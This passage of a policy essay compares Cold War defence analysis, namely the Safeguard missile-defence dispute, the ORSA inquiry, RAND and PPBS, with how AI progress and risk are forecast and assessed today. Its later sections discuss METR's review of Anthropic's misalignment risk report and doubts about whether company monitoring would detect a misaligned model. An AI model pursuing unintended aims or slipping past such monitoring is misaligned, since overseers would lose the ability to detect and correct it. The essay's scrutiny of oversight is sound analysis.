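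An invented example shows how much that last input matters. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms, and its effective workforce doubles each time the algorithms become twice as efficient. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.8 times as much work as the one before, the workforce grows faster than the work required, so each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If each takes 2.2 times as much work, each takes 10 per cent longer.

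| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 23 months | 6.5 years |
| 2.0 times | 24 months | 10 years |
| 2.2 times | 25 months | 16 years |

Progress in the first row becomes infinitely fast after ten years, as the time horizon did in one version of the *AI 2027* model. Past data on algorithms are probably too noisy to distinguish 1.8 from 2.2, so a predicted date for the tenth doubling mostly reflects the modeller's opinion.

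The second column is much more robust. In every row, about two years of research cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter, so a compute threshold that regulators review only every two years will be badly out of date by each review. This a fortiori argument is legitimate as long as real progress is at least that fast, and according to the estimates, past progress in language models was faster.

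The conclusion that the speed-up has a limit also survives. If AI instantly does the work that takes nine-tenths of a research project's time, but people still need as long as before for the rest, the project can go at most ten times as fast. This limit holds however capable the AI is, as long as it can't speed up the last tenth. Experiments that need scarce chips could set a similar limit.

Some data on the feedback loop are now available. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

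This is much better evidence than a model's assumption, but it covers one company and the kind of task on which AI does best. Estimating AI's share of the speed-up also requires judging how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. Days later Anthropic said it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

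A doubled pace also fits every row of the table, because AI can double the amount of research done when it is first introduced, whether later improvements become easier or harder to find. To tell the rows apart, METR would have to repeat the measurement as the models improve and adjust for any growth in Anthropic's staff and computing power. If the adjusted pace keeps rising, the first row becomes more likely. If it levels off at about twice the old rate, the feedback is weaker than the fastest forecasts assume.

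## Who commissions the analysis and who checks it

In the spring of 1969 President Nixon wanted money for Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles meant mainly to protect Minuteman missiles in their underground silos. US senators wanted to know what share of the Minutemen would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s without it, and two analysts gave them very different answers. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the bomber base study and supported Safeguard, estimated 5 per cent. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst who opposed it, estimated 25 per cent. Rathjens confirmed both figures in a letter reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971).

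The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, sided with Wohlstetter. He said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive an attack by 500 Soviet SS-9s carrying three warheads each, according to *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969) in the New Zealand newspaper the Press.

### Where the gap came from

The calculation itself is short. If an attacker aims n warheads at a silo, then:

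chance that the silo survives = (1 − r × p)ⁿ

Here r is the chance that a warhead arrives and works, and p is the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo. The value of p depends on the warhead's accuracy and explosive power and on the strength of the silo, as in the earlier formula for attacks on bomber bases.

Suppose 500 missiles with three warheads each attack 1,000 silos, so that half the silos receive two warheads and half receive one. If 80 per cent of the missiles work (r) and a working warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo (p), about 24 per cent of the silos attacked once survive and 6 per cent of those attacked twice, or 15 per cent overall. Wohlstetter also assumed "reprogramming", in which Soviet commanders would see which missiles had failed and fire others at the same targets. If they could replace every failure, all the silos would receive at least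 one working warhead, and only 4 per cent would survive.

| Chance that a working warhead destroys the silo | Survivors if commanders replace failures | Survivors if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 15% |
| 80% | 17% | 24% |

These are round numbers rather than the two men's actual inputs, although *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) gives 95 per cent as Wohlstetter's figure for p. The numbers show how easily reasonable people could arrive at figures as far apart as 5 and 25 per cent. A 36 per cent increase in the typical miss distance is enough to lower p from 95 to 80 per cent, and nobody in 1969 could know the accuracy of a 1975 Soviet weapon that closely.

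Wohlstetter's supporters denied that reprogramming explained the gap. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey pointed out that he had also tried smaller, one-megaton warheads without reprogramming and got about the same result, because each missile could carry more of them. This is consistent with the formula, since with six warheads per missile and a p of 80 per cent, each silo receives three warheads and about 5 per cent of silos survive.

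The forecast of Soviet forces was wrong for the date in question. The Soviet Union stopped at about 300 SS-9s and did not fit them with independently aimed warheads. But its later missiles threatened the silos, and Rathjens had told senators to expect this sometime in the 1970s. He thought the date mattered less than whether Safeguard would help once the silos were threatened.

Safeguard depended on a small number of interceptors and a few large, vulnerable radars. It would help only if the Soviet force was large enough to destroy too many Minutemen but too small to overwhelm the defense. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in the same collection that this range was so narrow that the Soviet Union would have had trouble building a force within it even on purpose. Officials had suggested that the Soviet Union might build 50 SS-9s a year, which would carry 150 warheads. If Safeguard could stop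 150 warheads, one more year of production would offset its effect.

The Senate nevertheless let Safeguard go ahead in August 1969, by 51 votes to 50. Within months, according to a memorandum on the panel's work (PSAC 1970), a panel of the President's science advisers was arguing that Safeguard's components were inferior to alternatives for defending Minuteman missiles against an advanced threat. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

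### An inquiry into the experts

Wohlstetter thought his opponents had broken professional standards. In November 1969 he asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to investigate. ORSA's council agreed within days, and a committee of six investigated. Rathjens and his allies did not belong to ORSA and declined to take part. The committee's report filled the September 1971 issue of ORSA's journal, with about ten pages of guidelines for analysts and 63 pages on the Safeguard testimony.

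It was harsh on the opponents. A Joseph Alsop column reprinted in the Congressional Record quotes its finding that Rathjens had committed "specific abuses of professional standards". Two of his colleagues, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, had presented unofficial calculations as official. The three had also charged the cost of all twelve planned Safeguard sites to the defence of Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. Rathjens admitted one error, which was to say that Wohlstetter had assumed Soviet commanders could replace every failed missile. Wohlstetter had apparently allowed for 15 per cent of failures that they could not replace. In the example above, this allowance raises the share of survivors from 4 to about 6.5 per cent.

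The council split eight to five over whether to publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter that took the opponents' side. It noted that two of the eight had helped draft the report. The five dissenters objected to the society acting as a court and said referees should have reviewed the work. The newsletter also reported that one committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Defense Department official during the debate, and that Rathjens had once removed him from a position of responsibility. Berger disputed Rathjens's account, according to Alsop.

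People's views of the report largely matched their views of Safeguard. Doty wrote that, among the people he knew who understood the subject well, every opponent of missile defence criticised the report and every supporter but one approved of it. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the society's president, Robert Machol, and suggested follow-up work to interest the weekly magazines. Philip Morse, the society's first president, said he would leave if most members approved of the report, because the society would have become "a pressure group rather than a scientific society".

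In *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, Machol (1982) called the Senate debate salutary because it brought the technological arguments fully before the public for the first time. That is a fair point about the debate, but it doesn't vindicate the inquiry, which began after the vote and reported two years later.

### What a committee of analysts could settle

Some of the committee's work was useful. Its analysts could tell whether a witness had misread a chart, left out an assumption or presented a private estimate as official, which a senator could not easily do. Several of the report's critics praised the guidelines that told analysts to disclose their assumptions and test how much the results depended on them.

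The committee had no special knowledge of which Soviet forces and tactics were plausible, but it took positions on them by deciding what each side had to prove. One disputed tactic was "pin-down", in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky thought this unrealistic. The committee replied that anyone who doubted it must consider all reasonable tactics and "demonstrate that none of them will succeed". For reprogramming, by contrast, Wohlstetter had to say only that methods existed, and the committee spent nine pages working out how they might operate.

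The committee's general rule was equally lopsided. Supporters of missile defence should show that it was desirable in one reasonable set of future circumstances, while opponents should show that it was undesirable in all of them. Garwin compared this to car insurance, which is certainly worth having in some futures. Whether to buy it depends on the price and on how likely those futures are. Almost any weapon would pass this test, so the rule in effect favoured building them.

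Douglas Brooks, an operations analyst, made what is probably the most damaging criticism. He said that the committee had checked the calculation of Minuteman's vulnerability but lost sight of the calculation's purpose, which was to help planners decide how much extra protection, if any, Safeguard should give Minuteman as one part of the deterrent. The committee partly conceded this in its last two pages. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, answered that a wider inquiry would have been far beyond the society's means. That may be true, but Wohlstetter had asked for an inquiry into vulnerability, where his case was strongest, and had said that the society need not cover everything else. Even an accurate review can give readers the wrong impression of a dispute if one side chose the question.

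Doty proposed instead that each congressional committee hire a small, balanced group of technical consultants for its two-year term. The consultants would help choose witnesses, question them at the hearing, and require written answers to anything the hearing could not cover. If testimony still conflicted, they could recommend further sessions. They would then give the committee a written evaluation before the vote.

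The guidelines had some effect outside the society. *Advantages and Limitations of Computer Simulation in Decision Making*, a 1973 report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, recommended that the Pentagon adopt similar rules for reporting studies and arrange regular independent reviews of its models. GAO had surveyed 132 of the models and found that nobody had independently checked the input data for about a third of them. The Pentagon endorsed the principles but said its existing directives were adequate, though GAO's 1980 report on combat models suggests they were inadequate.

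### Working for a client

After leaving Douglas, RAND no longer depended on a manufacturer, but the Air Force still supplied most of its money. RAND insisted on choosing its own subjects. It also had a broad contract for research on air warfare, so the Air Force was not buying its studies one at a time.

RAND's answers seem to have been fairly independent of its client, the Air Force. Its analysts recommended turboprops when the Air Force wanted jets, and warned that its bomber bases were dangerously exposed. The Air Force's influence is easier to see in the questions RAND studied. Both studies assumed that Air Force bombers would carry out the nuclear attack, while the Navy was competing for that mission. An organisation that studies air power for the Air Force will naturally spend its time on aircraft, so nobody needed to censor a report to get this result.

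When RAND's economists moved to the Pentagon in 1961, their client became the Secretary of Defense, and they began using the Air Force's own method to challenge its proposals. *Cost/Effectiveness: Tool or Club?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1963, reports that a service that wanted a weapon had to submit studies of perhaps four or five alternatives, with the costs, forces and targets destroyed for each. The service often ended up with one that was not its first choice. Admiral George Anderson, who had just retired as head of the Navy, complained that analysts now worked above the professional military instead of advising it. General Thomas White, a former head of the Air Force, wrote in 1963 that he was alarmed by the "tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual in Washington.

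Much of this was resentment at losing power, but the magazine also made a substantive complaint, that analysts tended to assume every alternative on the list could do the job. A missile may destroy a known target more cheaply than a bomber, but it can't search for a target whose position nobody knows. The magazine was less convincing when it said that there would be no Polaris submarines if cost-effectiveness were the only consideration. The magazine itself reported that McNamara's calculations included the forces an enemy would destroy in a first strike, and submarines did well on that measure.

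The magazine also observed that either side in a dispute about strategy could use cost-effectiveness to argue its case. The services learned to do so. By 1973, according to GAO, the builders of the Pentagon's models included the Air Force's own studies office, RAND and Boeing, which made bombers. Competing studies can be a decent check, since each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, but only if both sides can see the data and somebody in charge understands the rebuttals.

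### The case against PPBS

The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) was meant to make such analysis routine across the whole government. Its best-known critic was the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticized it in *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966) and *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969).

Wildavsky argued that PPBS hid political choices inside technical ones. Officials had to group spending into programmes, and the grouping determined which activities competed with each other. A job-training scheme might look expensive beside other education spending and cheap beside welfare payments. Somebody also had to decide whose benefits counted and how much. Under ordinary budgeting, agencies and Congress started from last year's figures and bargained over small changes. Wildavsky saw an advantage in this, because people could agree on a sum of money without agreeing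 on what it was for.

Wildavsky also thought that nobody knew how to do what the system required. To compare all its programmes, an agency would need to know the aims and effects of each one. Most agencies had neither the data nor the analysts, so they produced large amounts of paper that their leaders ignored. The Pentagon was a misleading model for them, because it could draw on people who had spent years studying defence at RAND, and its Secretary wanted their work. Wildavsky still wanted a few good studies of important decisions, but he thought that requiring analysis of everything occupied the people who could have done them.

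Charles Schultze, President Johnson's former budget director, gave the main reply in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He accepted that budgets come from bargaining and said that analysis could improve the bargain by showing each side what it was giving up. In his view, analysts should openly advocate for efficiency, since every other interest already had an advocate. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith added that when assumptions are explicit, opponents can at least find the ones they reject.

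Schultze's reply is a good defence of analysis, but it does not answer Wildavsky's practical objection. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement for civilian agencies in 1971, while the Pentagon kept its version. This roughly fits Wildavsky's explanation, although an office can also keep a procedure for decades out of habit.

### Companies that assess their own models

RAND at least did not manufacture the bombers it evaluated. In AI, the same developer often builds the model, holds the data, decides which dangers to examine, writes the risk report and then decides whether to release the model.

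Anthropic claimed in one such report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR published a review of that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

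The reason for the agreement matters because an argument based on limited ability goes out of date as ability grows. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew by roughly 80 per cent between July and the publication of the review. A conclusion based on proven safeguards would not weaken so quickly.

METR also was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and assessors report "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high. A report of "low" reduces the chance of high risk only to about 14 per cent. If the assessors missed a high risk just 10 per cent of the time, the same report would reduce that chance to under 3 per cent.

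METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report alone would therefore have been too optimistic. METR's review was much better than ORSA's in one respect, because METR examined whether the evidence supported the conclusion and was willing to accept the conclusion while criticising the evidence.

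### Assessors inside the companies

AI developers have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

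Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners have more authority. A bank cannot choose or refuse its examiners, and a regulator can order it to change what it does. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR can only publish its criticism. An assessor who depends on an invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with the host, much as RAND did with the Air Force. The SAFE AI Act's proposal to place government evaluators inside AI companies would remove this particular pressure.

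The scopes that OpenAI agrees on with its assessors carry the same risk as the scope of the ORSA inquiry. If a company and an assessor agree to examine how well the company monitors its models, the assessor may do that perfectly without ever asking whether the company should be training the next one. And a report held back for three or four months may describe models that the company has already replaced.

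Secrecy similarly limited the 1969 debate. The United States had considered reprogramming for its own Minutemen and rejected it, which was useful evidence about whether Soviet planners would rely on it. But Rathjens could say only that he did not believe the United States used the technique. Garwin, who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, was able to correct Foster's claim to senators that he had discussed Safeguard with the committee before the decision. According to Garwin, Foster first brought it to the committee three days after Nixon announced it.

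Classified defence analysis still had more readers with an interest in finding mistakes than an AI company's private evidence does. The Army, Navy, Air Force and CIA all saw secret intelligence on Soviet missiles and gave the President competing forecasts. Members of Congress could ask for closed hearings. When an AI company keeps its evidence private, its competitors can't see it, and the government may not see it either. A handful of assessors then do the checking that several rival agencies did for defence analysis. They may do it well, but nobody else has the access needed to check their work.

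### Who pays for independent research

Much of the money for outside organisations has come from a few sources. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson built their forecasting models, has funded Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and RAND's work on AI. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to draft the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI.

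This doesn't show that the research is wrong, and these organisations have often criticised one another's work. But when several of them agree, their conclusions are not fully independent evidence. A funder worried about catastrophic risks will tend to support people who share the worry, and those people will study compute thresholds more than, say, the harm from slower medical research. As with RAND and the Air Force, the funding probably influences the choice of questions more than the answers.

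Money from AI companies raises a more direct problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems Epoch AI created to test models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test, and later said it should have been more open. The score may have been sound, but readers needed to know about OpenAI's role to judge it, and at first they did not. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

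Public funding is an obvious alternative. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give it technical advice of its own. The office wrote *The Effects of Nuclear War*, and Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. The British government's AI Security Institute now tests advanced models at public expense, so it does not have to please a donor or a customer. But it has generally relied on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models before release, and more public money would not give it the right to demand that access.
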